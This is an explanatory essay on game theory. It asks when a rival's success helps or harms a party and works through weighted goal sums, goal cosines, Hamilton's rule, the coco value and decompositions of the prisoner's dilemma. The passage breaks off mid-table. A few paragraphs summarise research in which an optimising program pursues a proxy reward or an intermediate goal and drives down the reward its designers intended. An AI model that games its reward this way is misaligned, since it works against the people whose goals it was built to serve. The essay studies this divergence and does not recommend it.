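# Does a rival's success help or harm you? Shared and opposed goals between people, groups and AI systems

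## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets also depends on what the others do. A party is anything that has goals and acts on them, whether a person, a group, a state or an AI system. One of the field's basic concerns is how one party's success affects another. A second bakery on a street can take customers from the first, or draw so many people to the street that both sell more bread. A neighbouring country that learns to grow more grain may become a better trading partner or feed a larger army. Whether a rival's success helps or harms you depends on what the rival wants, how far others share those goals, and whether everyone needs the same land, money or votes.

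A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, asked whether one side gains or loses when its opponent starts to make choices that serve the opponent's own goals better. The comment was on "Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians", a post of April 2011 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just visited a group of the forum's readers in New York. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous essay on what later became of the movement, quotes the aim he set them: to find and test methods of making people more effective, and to "optimize everything in sight". Optimising here means steering the world towards outcomes that score higher on some set of goals. The commenter's question arises because methods that make people more effective can reach opponents as easily as friends.

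The commenter answered that it depends on how many goals the two parties share, how many they oppose each other on, and how much the shared goals matter relative to the opposed ones. A shared goal is one both parties want advanced, and an opposed goal is one they want moved in opposite directions. The comment left out unrelated goals, which only one party cares about. These make little difference as long as the parties do not compete for the same resources.

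### Egg-breakers and aliens

To say whether a party gains or loses on balance, we need a single measure for very different goals. Economists and game theorists use a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the party prefers. If a woman prefers a quiet home with a long commute to a noisy home with a short one, the first outcome gets the higher number. A goal's weight is how much it counts toward that number relative to the party's other goals. Roughly, a rival's improvement is good for a party if its effects on the party's goals, each multiplied by that goal's weight, add up to more than zero.

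The commenter's first example borrows from *Gulliver's Travels*, Jonathan Swift's 1726 satire, in which Big-Endians and Little-Endians quarrel bitterly over which end of an egg to break. Suppose the two factions agree on nearly everything else that matters to them, such as good harvests, safe roads and healthy children. If the Little-Endians become much better at getting what they want, harvests, roads and health improve for both factions. Everyone also ends up breaking eggs at the little end, which the Big-Endians dislike, but this loss is small compared with their gains. The Big-Endians still come out ahead, though by less than the Little-Endians, and by less than if they had become more capable themselves. An *Endian conflict* is a dispute of this kind, between parties whose shared goals far outweigh their opposed ones.

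A goal's importance here depends on how much the parties would give up for it, and people may argue loudly over things for which they would give up very little. Swift's egg-breakers are an awkward example of a trivial dispute, because in his story eleven thousand people have chosen death over breaking their eggs at the small end, which suggests that the egg mattered a great deal to them. The commenter, however, stipulates that the issue is trivial by the factions' own standards.

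The other example is about aliens who want to fill the atmospheres of planets like Earth with cyanide so that they can settle there. People want oxygen, which is poisonous to the aliens. If the aliens get better at reaching their goals, they get more of the planets and people get fewer, whether through harder bargaining, war or faster exploration. An *oxygen-cyanide conflict* is a dispute between parties whose opposed goals far outweigh their shared ones. According to the comment, this example depends on planetary surfaces being the most valuable thing at stake. If both species cared more about scientific knowledge than about land, better alien scientists might make up for some lost planets.

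An instrumental goal is one that a party holds as a means to something else, while a final goal is one it holds for its own sake. The aliens' goal of getting cyanide is instrumental, because they want it in order to live somewhere. A conflict over instrumental goals can end when the parties find a better means. The commenter suggested that both species might do well to alter their own bodies so that they could breathe whatever air a planet has. The comment also suggested that the Endians could alter themselves to care less about eggs. That would be harder to accept if the egg matters to them for its own sake, because they would be giving up part of what they want.

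The same distinction affects how greater competence changes a conflict. Take a government that wages war as a means to wealth or security. If war is a poor way to get either, the government will fight less as it gets better at pursuing its goals. A government that wants to dominate its neighbours as an end in itself will instead dominate them more efficiently.

The commenter did not claim to know how many real conflicts between human groups are of each kind, but would have been surprised if a significant number were not Endian. From this guess, the commenter concluded that making everyone better at reaching their goals, opponents included, would generally leave everyone better off. That conclusion depends entirely on the guess, and the comment offered no count of actual conflicts.

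### Gains for everyone and gains at someone's expense

Another participant in the discussion hoped this was right but doubted it, arguing that socialists and libertarians differ far more deeply than egg-breakers do. The participant's example was a population of 100 people with 10 units of utility each. They can stay as they are, or one person chosen at random can gain 990 units while the other 99 lose 9 each. The second option leaves one person with 1,000 units and everyone else with 1, but raises the total from 1,000 to 1,099, or 10.99 per person.

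The participant thought the equal distribution was better than the draw, despite the familiar argument that every rational person must prefer the draw because it has the higher expected utility. The draw gives a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 units and a 99 per cent chance of 1 unit, which averages 10.99, while the equal distribution gives a certain 10. The participant argued that many people sincerely welcome a world in which a few win enormously and many lose, and that many others would sacrifice some progress for more equal lives. The two groups start from different premises, and it was hard to see what could reconcile them.

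The first commenter replied that the original claim was about a different situation. In the objector's example, one person gains and the others lose. The commenter had meant a case in which everyone starts with 10 units, one person gains 1,010, and everyone else gains 10. The inequality is practically the same, with the winner ending up 999 units ahead of the neighbours in the objector's example and 1,000 ahead in the commenter's. But in the commenter's example the neighbours double their units instead of losing nine tenths of them.

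Economists call the change in the reply a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, because it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. This test avoids a problem with adding up utilities. A utility function describes one party's preferences on an arbitrary scale, so doubling every number in it doesn't change what that party prefers. A sum like 1,099 therefore means something only if we assume a way to compare one person's units with another's. The Pareto test doesn't need that assumption, because it compares each person only with their own earlier position.

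However, the objector's draw is a Pareto improvement only if one judges it beforehand, when nobody knows who will win and everyone's expected utility goes up. Afterwards, 99 people are worse off. A person who turns the draw down because she cares about equality is not making a mistake. Her utility function would have to include that concern, which the numbers in the example leave out.

The reply settles the logical question but not the factual one. The commenter admitted not knowing whether socialists and libertarians fit the first case or the second. The objector was willing to call disputes over whether gay or mixed-race couples may marry as trivial as disputes over how to break an egg. A couple waiting to marry would disagree. Each party gives an issue its own weight, so a dispute can be trivial to one side and central to the other.

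### Three kinds of game

Game theorists sort interactions by how each party's payoff, or utility, relates to the others'. In a common-interest game, the payoffs always coincide. Two rescuers looking for the same lost hiker both succeed when either finds her, so each is glad if the other is good at searching.

In a zero-sum game, such as poker at a private table, whatever one player wins, the others lose. If one player improves, the others do worse, partly because they can no longer profit from that player's mistakes. Contests for a fixed number of prizes work in much the same way, because better performances don't create more winners. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* gives the example of Olympic sport, where a performance that would have won in the 1950s would not even qualify today.

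Mixed-motive games lie between these, with payoffs that partly coincide and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is also the starting point of *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a LessWrong essay on how learning systems influence one another. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0.

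This game casts doubt on the hopeful conclusion about optimising everyone. Suppose that both players cooperate at first, out of habit. Then one of them looks for better choices and finds that defecting gives it 5 instead of 3, while the other's payoff drops to 0. Once the other player also learns to defect, both get 1. Both have become better at choosing for themselves, yet they have less than when they cooperated. Standard learning agents do fail to cooperate in the repeated game, and *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* takes that failure as its core puzzle. Endians could fall into the same trap, since both factions may want the sea wall kept in repair but prefer that the other pay for it.

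The kind of game people are playing depends on how much they value each outcome, as well as on the rules. In the board game Castle Panic, the players defend a castle together and win or lose together, but if they win, one of them also earns the title of Master Slayer. The rules do not specify how much the title is worth compared with the victory. If the players care only about winning, this is a common-interest game. If several of them badly want the title, it is a mixed-motive game. If only one does, the others can let that player have it without giving up anything they want.

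### Capability, power and effort

Whether a party gains from its rival's success is at least three questions, which can have different answers for the same two parties. The rival may become more capable while everything else stays the same. The rival may gain power over decisions that the party used to make. Or the party may spend its own effort on the rival's goals.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a country has 100 districts, and the Big-Endians and the Little-Endians govern 50 each. Each district's roads and clinics are worth 10 units to the Big-Endians, whoever runs them. In the districts the Little-Endians govern, everyone has to break eggs at the small end, which makes each of those districts worth 1 unit less to the Big-Endians. The Big-Endians therefore start with 50 × 10 + 50 × 9 = 950 units.

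Suppose the Little-Endians become 20 per cent better at providing roads and clinics but keep the same districts. Each of their districts is now worth 12 − 1 = 11 units to the Big-Endians, whose total rises to 1,050. If the Little-Endians instead govern no better but take 20 districts from the Big-Endians, the Big-Endians' total falls to 30 × 10 + 70 × 9 = 930. The Little-Endians have the same goals in both cases, but they help the Big-Endians by governing better and harm them by expanding.

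In practice the two changes tend to come together, because capable parties win elections, contracts and wars. Whether the Big-Endians gain overall then depends on how much the Little-Endians have improved. If the Little-Endians have become 20 per cent better, the Big-Endians can lose every district and still be ahead, with 100 × 11 = 1,100 units. If the Little-Endians have become only 4 per cent better, the Big-Endians gain a little if they keep their own districts (970 units), but lose if the Little-Endians use their new skill to win every district (940 units). Handing over a district benefits the Big-Endians only if the Little-Endians' advantage in running it is worth more than the 1 unit the Big-Endians lose over the eggs.

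The two examples in the original comment turn out differently partly because of the parties' goals and partly because of what the rival does with its new ability. When the Endians improve, their opponents benefit because the things both want get done better. When the aliens improve, they do damage by getting control of more planets. A rival with fairly similar goals can therefore still do harm if it uses its ability mostly to take control.

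Whether to help a rival also depends on what else the same effort could achieve. Suppose a Big-Endian engineer can add 5 units to the Big-Endians' total by working at home. If they lend her to a Little-Endian district, she spends most of her time on drains, which adds 4 units to the Big-Endians' total, and the rest on enforcing the egg rule, which subtracts 1. Lending her therefore brings them 3 units more than leaving her idle, but 2 units less than keeping her at home. So the Big-Endians can consistently be glad when the Little-Endians succeed and still do nothing to help them. Lending her could become the better choice if the Little-Endians' drains were so bad that her work did more good there than at home, or if the Little-Endians offered something in return.

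## Adding up shared and opposed goals

To put numbers on these effects, we can treat the world as a list of issues, each of which can move up or down. The state of the roads is one issue, the size of the harvest is another, and the share of eggs that people break at the small end is a third. Call the two parties A and B. If x₁ is how far the first issue moves, x₂ how far the second moves, and so on, the simplest model makes the change in A's utility a weighted sum:

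a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here a₁ is A's weight on the first issue. It is positive if A wants that issue to go up, negative if A wants it to go down, and zero if A doesn't care. B's weights are b₁ to bₙ. The parties share a goal when their weights on an issue have the same sign, and their goals are opposed when the weights have opposite signs. If only one weight is zero, the goal is unrelated.

When B gets better at reaching its goals and moves some of the issues, the sum above is A's gain or loss. The sum doesn't include B's weights, which matter to A only because they determine which way and how hard B pushes.

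Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people want, uses the same kind of sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) works out what each person gains from an AI model by multiplying the model's effects by that person's preferences. It compares the effects to quantities of goods and the preferences to marginal valuations, meaning what one more unit of each good is worth to a person given how things are now. The weights here are best read as marginal valuations too, because a party that already has excellent roads will not give up much for slightly better ones.

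### Ten issues

Suppose A and B both give each of ten issues a weight of 1. They agree on nine and disagree on the tenth. B then becomes more capable and moves each issue one unit in the direction it prefers. B gains 10. A gains 9 on the shared issues and loses 1 on the opposed one, for a net gain of 8. This is the situation of the Endians in the earlier example, with the eggs as the tenth issue.

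Whether A gains depends on how much each issue matters to A, as well as on how many issues A and B share. If A's weight on the tenth issue, the opposed one, is 12 instead of 1, B's success brings A 9 − 12 = −3, while B still gains 10. A breaks even at a weight of 9, when the opposed issue matters to A as much as the other nine together.

The number of issues also depends on how finely we divide them. "Good roads" can be one issue or 50 separate roads, and listing the roads separately adds 49 points of agreement even though the parties' goals haven't changed. Weighting the issues avoids this problem, because the weight on good roads must be divided among the 50 roads. We therefore learn little from a finding that two groups agree on 90 per cent of questions until we know what each group would give up to get its way on the other 10 per cent.

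How far each issue can move matters as much as its weight. Suppose the weights are equal again, but the nine shared goals are nearly met. Harvests are good, most roads are sound, and few children fall ill. However capable B becomes, it can move each of these issues only 0.05 further, while it can still move the eggs a full unit. A now gets 9 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.55, and B gets 9 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.45. B's success helped A in the first version of the example and now harms it, although nobody's goals have changed. A would break even if each shared issue moved by one ninth of a unit, or about 0.11.

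Economists call this satiation, meaning that a party has so much of something that more adds little or nothing. Two parties can therefore be allies while both are poor and become rivals once their common problems are mostly solved. A may owe much of its comfort to B's past work and still lose from B's next improvement. B is also likely to make things worse for A by shifting its effort to the eggs, because it can still gain the most there.

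### The angle between two parties' goals

In the ten-issue example, B moved every issue by a fixed amount, but a party can usually choose where to use its ability. Suppose each issue is one dimension and B can move the world a fixed distance in any direction. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared movements, so moving ten issues by one unit each covers a distance of √10, or about 3.16.

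B does best by moving the world in the direction of its own weights, which means moving an issue twice as far if it matters twice as much. A's weights also form a direction, and A would go that way if it had the same ability. When B moves the world instead, A gets a fraction of what it could have got for itself, and that fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

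Here |a| is the length of A's list of weights, again the square root of the sum of squares, and |b| is the length of B's. A cosine of 1 means the parties want the same movements in the same proportions. A cosine of −1 means they want exactly opposite movements. At 0 the two directions are at right angles, so B's success neither helps nor harms A.

With ten equally weighted issues, the cosine is the number of shared issues minus the number of opposed ones, divided by ten. Nine shared and one opposed gives 0.8, six and four gives 0.2, and five and five gives 0. In the six-to-four case, A gains from B's success only a fifth of what it could have gained by using B's ability itself, because the four opposed issues cancel four of the six shared ones.

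Unrelated goals bring the cosine closer to zero without changing its sign. Suppose A and B share nine goals and oppose each other on one, which gives a cosine of 0.8 when all the weights are equal in size. If B also has ten goals that A doesn't care about, each with a weight of 1 like the others, the cosine falls to about 0.57. B now uses part of its ability on goals that don't affect A.

Economists have also used the cosine to study pay. An employer who cannot check everything a worker does has to pay by some measure of performance, such as sales, and the measure may reward things the employer doesn't want. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described such measures by their distortion and their risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, credits Baker with using the cosine between what the employer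 values and what the measure rewards. Budde also showed that if the worker doesn't mind risk, the total surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of the worker's effort) is the best possible surplus times the square of the cosine.

At a cosine of 0.8, the two get 64 per cent of the best possible surplus. The cosine is squared because each unit of effort produces only 0.8 times as much value for the employer, who therefore pays for only 0.8 times as much effort. The same would apply to A if it had to pay for B's work instead of getting the benefit free.

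Budde's result holds only if the tasks are independent and equally demanding. In one of Budde's examples, the employer cares only about the first of two tasks, while the measure rewards both equally. The squared cosine is 0.5, but the employer and worker get 75 per cent of the best possible surplus. This is because doing either task makes the other easier, so even a worker who wanted only what the employer wants would do some of both. Similarly, a party that cares only about clinics can benefit from a neighbour that builds roads, if good roads make clinics cheaper to run. The angle between two parties' goals can therefore overstate the difference in the work they would choose to do.

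The cosine can also make two parties' goals look closer than they are. The geometric result assumes that B can move in any direction, and that B gets further by spreading its effort than by putting it all into one issue. Suppose instead that a unit of effort moves any issue by one unit, however far that issue has already moved. Both parties give eggs, where they disagree, a weight of 2, and the nine issues where they agree a weight of 1 each. The cosine is 5/13, or about 0.38, so A should gain from B's ability. But B gains 2 per unit of effort on eggs and only 1 on any other issue, so it puts all its effort into eggs, and A loses 2 for every unit of effort B has.

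*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a more extreme example. Someone can stay at an intermediate stage or go on to a final goal, which gives a very large reward followed by a very long time with no reward. A loses 1 for every period at the intermediate stage, whereas B gets a tiny reward there. They value the final goal equally, and so highly that their two lists of weights point in almost the same direction. Yet B stays at the intermediate stage for good, because the final goal's reward, averaged over the long wait that follows, is smaller than the tiny reward. As a result, A loses 1 in every period.

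In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied programs that choose actions in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, to collect as much reward as possible. They optimised one set of rewards, which corresponds to B's goals, and tracked what happened to another, which corresponds to A's. They showed that if the angle between the two sets of rewards is less than 90 degrees, and the program starts away from the limits of what is possible in its world, the second reward must rise at first. When the program reaches one of those limits, it has to turn and move along the limit, and the new direction may lower the second reward.

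In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the second reward rose and then fell. A fall was less likely when the angle was small. The researchers drew the rewards and many of the worlds at random, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often this happens between real parties. But it suggests that a positive cosine is a better guide to B's first improvements than to its later ones.

### New capability and transferred capability

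If the geometric result holds, we can use the cosine to answer the questions about capability and power that the 100 districts illustrated. One unit of capability here is the amount that would bring A a gain of 1 if A used it. If B acquires a new unit and A keeps everything it had, A's gain equals the cosine. If the unit moves from A to B, A still gains the cosine from B's use of it, but loses the 1 it would have gained from using it. At a cosine of 0.8, A gains 0.8 when B acquires a new unit and loses 0.2 when a unit moves from A to B.

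| Shared and opposed issues | Effect on A of one new unit for B | Effect on A of one unit moving from A to B | How much more B must achieve with the unit for A to gain from the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | over 1.25 times as much |
| 6 and 4 | +0.2 | −0.8 | over 5 times as much |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −1 | no amount is enough |
| 4 and 6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | no amount is enough |

If B is no more skilled than A, every transfer of control to B leaves A worse off unless their goals match perfectly. The loss can be negligible when their goals are close, but when their goals are far apart, B has to be far more skilled than A before A should want B in charge.

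As with the districts, B may gain new capability and take some of A's at the same time. At a cosine of 0.8, A benefits overall as long as B takes fewer than four units from A for every new unit it creates. At 0.2, the limit is a quarter of a unit. So a moderate fall in agreement greatly reduces how much capability A can lose and still benefit.

### When help is worth its cost

A may also spend its own effort on making B succeed. Whether that pays depends on A's stake in B, which is how much A gains for each unit that B gains. In the first ten-issue example, A gains 8 when B gains 10, so its stake is 0.8. If helping costs A an amount c and brings B a benefit b, A should help when

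s × b > c

where s is the stake. At a stake of 0.8, B's benefit has to be more than 1.25 times A's cost, and at 0.2 it has to be more than five times the cost. The cost includes whatever else A could have done with the same effort, which is why the Big-Endians kept their engineer at home.

Biologists arrived at this rule by asking why animals help one another. Gilbert Roberts published it in 2005, according to *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote. It generalises an older rule by the biologist William Hamilton, that natural selection favours helping when r × b > c, where b is the recipient's gain in survival and reproduction, c is the helper's loss, and r is their genetic relatedness. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* defines relatedness as how much more likely the two are to share a gene variant than two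 random members of the population. Roberts replaced relatedness with stake, so that the rule also covers unrelated parties who depend on each other in some other way.

*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* puts measured values into Hamilton's rule. Some of these small birds help to raise other birds' broods, which lowers their own chance of survival by 23 percentage points. A helper raises each chick's chance of surviving to join the adult population by about 6 percentage points, in broods that average almost nine chicks. It also slightly improves the survival of the male it helps. The helper's average relatedness to the brood is only 0.16. The benefits weighted by relatedness still come to roughly 0.05 on the study's scale, against a loss to the helper of about 0.03, so a small stake in others' success can justify a large sacrifice if the benefit to them is large enough.

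A close relationship also doesn't justify help that achieves little. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* gives the example of *Megaponera* ants, which raid termite colonies. The ants don't help a colony mate injured in a raid if it is too old for help to achieve much, even though they are related to it.

In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis (2015) rewrote the rule in terms of need. If the recipient needs the help d times as much as the giver does, giving benefits the giver overall when s > 1/d. Someone with a stake of 0.1 in a neighbour should share food if the neighbour needs it more than ten times as much. Shared goals that are nearly met add little to what A gains from B's success, but satiation also means that a party with nearly everything it needs can lose very little by helping others.

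*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines fitness interdependence as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. The paper compares it to a Ferris wheel. Two people in the same car rise and fall together, people in nearby cars mostly do, and for people in opposite cars, one rises as the other falls. Someone on the ground is unaffected. These positions correspond to cosines of 1, somewhat less than 1, −1 and 0. One real example in the paper is the *osotua* partnership among Maasai herders, in which partners are obliged to give each other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment. Each partner's survival may depend on the other's herd, so each has a stake in keeping that herd alive.

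A stake doesn't have to be mutual or known to the other party. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives the example of a tree that grows leaves for its own benefit and shades the organisms below. They have a stake in the tree's survival even if it gets nothing from them. The cosine can't represent this asymmetry, because the angle between A's goals and B's is the same in both directions. A stake also depends on how much the issues matter to each party. If A's weights in the ten-issue example were all 2 instead of 1, A would gain 16 when B gained 10, so its stake in B would be 1.6. B would gain 8 when A gained 20, so its stake in A would be 0.4.

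A stake above 1 means that A gains more from B's success than B does. Aktipis suggests that this can happen in nature when an individual is past reproductive age and its genes depend on younger relatives. Biologists can make this comparison because they can count both parties' gains in surviving offspring. People's utilities have no such common unit, so A's apparent stake depends on the arbitrary scale of its utility function. When applying the rule to people, it is safer to measure b and c by their effects on A alone, and to ask whether A would be better off helping than keeping its effort for itself.

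Stakes can also be negative, since a competitor may benefit from one's downfall. They can change too. Barclay and colleagues point out that a person about to leave a group has less reason to care how the other members do. In the ten-issue example, A's stake in B changes even though neither has moved away or changed its mind. Once the shared goals are nearly met, A loses 0.55 while B gains 1.45, so A's stake in B falls from 0.8 to about −0.38.

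A's stake also depends on the kind of help. If A makes B more capable in general, B can push on all ten issues, and A's stake is 0.8. If A instead builds B a clinic, all of the help goes to a shared goal, and A's stake is 1. This advantage disappears if B would have built the clinic anyway and spends the money it saves on all ten of its goals. In that case, A would have done better to give something B wouldn't have paid for.

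Barclay and colleagues add a reason to give more than the rule seems to allow. Help that requires a sacrifice can show others that the helper has a stake in them and is therefore likely to repay their trust. In terms of the rule, the trust a helper earns reduces the net loss from helping. Among the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, women who are good hunters give away a larger share of their catch than poor hunters do, and the most generous tend to hunt with each other. The women say they share because it brings trust and contentment to the group. In the researchers' mathematical model, such signalling can be stable, but this doesn't prove that Martu women share for that reason.

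### What the weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum treats each goal as separate, so a big enough gain on one always makes up for a loss on another. Suppose the aliens from the oxygen-cyanide example triple the harvest and remove the oxygen. Everyone would die, but with a high enough weight on food, the sum for people could still be positive. When goals depend on each other like this, as they often do, one opposed goal can wipe out the value of every shared one. Hamilton's rule has a similar limitation. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011), which tested the rule on simulated foraging robots, lists additive costs and benefits among the rule's assumptions.

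The model also assumes that both parties care about the same things in the world. Parents in two families may each want healthy children, but if they care only about their own, their goals are similar rather than shared. Better health in one family doesn't help the other unless something connects them, such as infection or a common doctor. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) reports exploratory simulations in which giving learning programs more similar targets improved their coordination when they had to act on a shared state, but made no difference when each program learned independently and its results did not depend on the others.

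Another assumption is that the parties don't draw on the same resources. If B's improvement in the ten-issue example had used land, money or labour that A needed, A could lose even on issues where the two agree.

Finally, the model holds A's behaviour fixed while B improves. In practice A will respond, sometimes to its own advantage. If B repairs all the roads, A can spend its road budget on something else. But the parties' responses can also leave both worse off. In the version where both give the eggs a weight of 2 and the other issues a weight of 1, if each party has ten units of effort and both spend them on the shared issues, each gets 20. But each does better by switching to the eggs, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When both switch, their efforts cancel out and each gets 0. If both then become twice as capable, their efforts still cancel out and each still gets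 0.

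## Measuring how far two parties' interests conflict

The cosine compares the weights two parties give to a list of issues, and it suits cases where one party's choice alone determines the outcome. In a game, the outcome depends on both parties' choices, so we have to compare what each party gets from every combination of choices.

Suppose A gets u in some outcome and B gets v. We can always write these payoffs as a common part, (u + v)/2, which both parties receive, and a zero-sum part, (u − v)/2, which A receives and B pays. Adding the two parts gives A's payoff, and subtracting the zero-sum part from the common part gives B's. The prisoner's dilemma from earlier splits like this:

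| Choices | A gets | B gets | Common part, to each | Zero-sum part, to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The goal correlation summarises the table in one number from −1 to 1. It is again the cosine, now of the two lists of payoffs after subtracting each party's average (here 2.25 for both). The prisoner's dilemma has a correlation of about −0.69. It is this low because the zero-sum part accounts for 84.7 per cent of the variation in payoffs, measured by squared distances from the average, and the common part for only 15.3 per cent. When both parties' payoffs vary equally, as they do here, the correlation is the common share minus the zero-sum share.

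Both parties gain 2 if they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, even though a correlation of −0.69 suggests that they are close to being enemies. The correlation is negative because of the two outcomes in which one party defects alone and gets 5 while the other gets 0. If A and B could bind themselves to make the same choice, those outcomes would be impossible and the correlation between the remaining payoffs would be 1. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it covers. It also counts all of them equally, although some may be much more likely than others.

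### The coco value

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used the same split to work out what each player should get if the two can make binding agreements and pay each other. They called the result the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Rong and Halpern (2018) apply it to the prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperative Equilibrium*. The best common payoff is 3, when both cooperate. The value of the zero-sum part is the most that A can guarantee itself in that part however B plays. This value is 0, because A can guarantee 0 by defecting and B can hold A to 0 by defecting too. A receives the best common payoff plus this value, and B receives the best common payoff minus it, so the coco value is (3, 3).

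The zero-sum part is half of A's lead over B, so its value reflects how well each party would do if they stopped cooperating and only tried to get ahead. We can use this to see how a new ability for B affects A. The ability can help A by raising the best common payoff, or harm A by weakening A's position in the zero-sum part.

Suppose B learns a better way of working together, which gives both parties 5 if A cooperates. If A defects, the payoffs are the same as when A defects against ordinary cooperation. The best common payoff rises from 3 to 5, the value of the zero-sum part stays at 0, and the coco value becomes (5, 5). Now suppose B instead acquires a weapon and that using it leaves A with −3 and B with 1, whatever A does. The best common payoff is still 3, but A can now guarantee only −2 in the zero-sum part, so the coco value is (1, 5). The parties still cooperate and B never uses the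 weapon, but A pays B 2 units because B would be far ahead if they fought.

Kalai and Kalai proved that the coco value is the only rule that meets five conditions, which Rong and Halpern set out:

- The players' payoffs add up to the highest total the game allows.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's result.
- Taking an option away from a player never improves that player's result.
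- A player who gets more than the other in every outcome doesn't end up with less.
- Giving a player a new option that only repeats a mixture of its existing ones changes nothing.

The third condition means that B's new ability can't make B worse off under the coco value, though it can raise or lower A's result. In games without binding agreements, however, a new option can hurt the party that gains it, because other parties change their behaviour in response.

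### Why the units matter

The first and fourth conditions compare A's payoffs with B's, although utilities have no common unit. Doubling all of B's payoffs would leave B's preferences unchanged.

The coco value nevertheless changes a lot. When A cooperates and B defects, B now gets 10 and A gets 0, so the best common payoff is 5 instead of 3. A can guarantee only −0.5 in the zero-sum part, because mutual defection now gives A 1 and B 2. The coco value becomes (4.5, 5.5). The players reach it when A cooperates, B defects, and B gives A 4.5 of its 10 units. B's remaining 5.5 units are worth 2.75 in its original units, so B does slightly worse than before, while A does 50 per cent better.

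Rong and Halpern deal with this by assuming that outcomes can be expressed in dollars and that both players value dollars the same way. That may be reasonable for two large firms dividing a profit, but it is harder to defend for a rich party and a poor one, or for parties that want things money can't buy.

The shares of variation have the same problem. Doubling B's payoffs raises the common part's share in the prisoner's dilemma from 15 to 22 per cent. Even two rescuers who want exactly the same thing appear to be partly in conflict if we measure their payoffs in different units. If one gets 1 for finding the hiker and the other gets 2, the zero-sum part accounts for a tenth of the variation. As the second rescuer's number grows, the zero-sum share approaches a half. So we can't say what proportion of their interests two parties have in common until we decide how to compare their utilities.

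The correlation avoids this, because subtracting the average and dividing by the length removes the units. It is −0.69 whether or not we double B's payoffs. But this also removes information about how much each party has at stake, so a party that would be mildly annoyed by an outcome counts as much as one that would be ruined by it.

For a large population, we can measure conflict without utilities by calculating the probability that two people picked at random want incompatible things on a given issue. In a town that is 60 per cent Big-Endian and 40 per cent Little-Endian, the probability that they disagree about which end of an egg to break is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. For harvests, it is zero if everyone wants a good one. The result also depends on where we draw the boundary of the population. If each faction lives in its own village, the probability of disagreement about eggs is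 zero within either village, even though everyone in one village disagrees with everyone in the other. This measure also ignores how much each issue matters to people, so a dispute over eggs can get the same score as a dispute over oxygen.

### Separating incentives from side effects

The split into common and zero-sum parts mixes two influences on a party's payoff. One is the effect of its own choice, which determines what it will do. The other is how others treat it regardless of what it chooses. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) separates them by first removing the "nonstrategic" part of a game, which for each player depends only on the others' choices.

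In the prisoner's dilemma, when B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating or 5 for defecting, an average of 4. When B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, an average of 0.5. These averages are the nonstrategic part of A's payoffs. Subtracting them leaves A with −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting when B cooperates, and −0.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting when B defects. B's payoffs can be split the same way.

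If we split these remaining payoffs into halves as before, the party that defects alone still gets 0.75 in the zero-sum part and the other gets −0.75. This apparent conflict only reflects each party's preference for defecting. Candogan and colleagues add a correction to the simple split that moves such preferences out of the zero-sum part, and in this game nothing remains there afterward.

The potential part does remain. They describe it as capturing interactions that are equivalent to a common-interest game. In a potential game, we can give every outcome a single score so that when one player alone changes its choice, the score changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the prisoner's dilemma, the score can be 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects, and 3 when both defect. The first party to defect gains 2 by switching, and the second gains 1, as in the original payoffs.

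The two parties therefore behave as if they were working together to raise this score. But the score is highest when both defect, which leaves each worse off than if both had cooperated. "Common interest" in this sense describes the parties' incentives, not their welfare.

Candogan and colleagues call the conflicting part of a game harmonic. In their road-sharing example, one driver wants to avoid a second driver, who wants to take the same road as the first. If they are on the same road, the first driver wants to switch, and if they are on different roads, the second does. In rock-paper-scissors, too, at least one player always wants to switch. Harmonic games almost never have a stable outcome in which each player makes a definite choice, but it is always stable for every player to choose at random, with equal probability for each option.

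Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, divide games into four parts, separating out payoffs that depend only on a player's own choice. For A, the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| Choices | Depends only on B's choice | Depends only on A's choice | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 3 |
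| A cooperates, B defects | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
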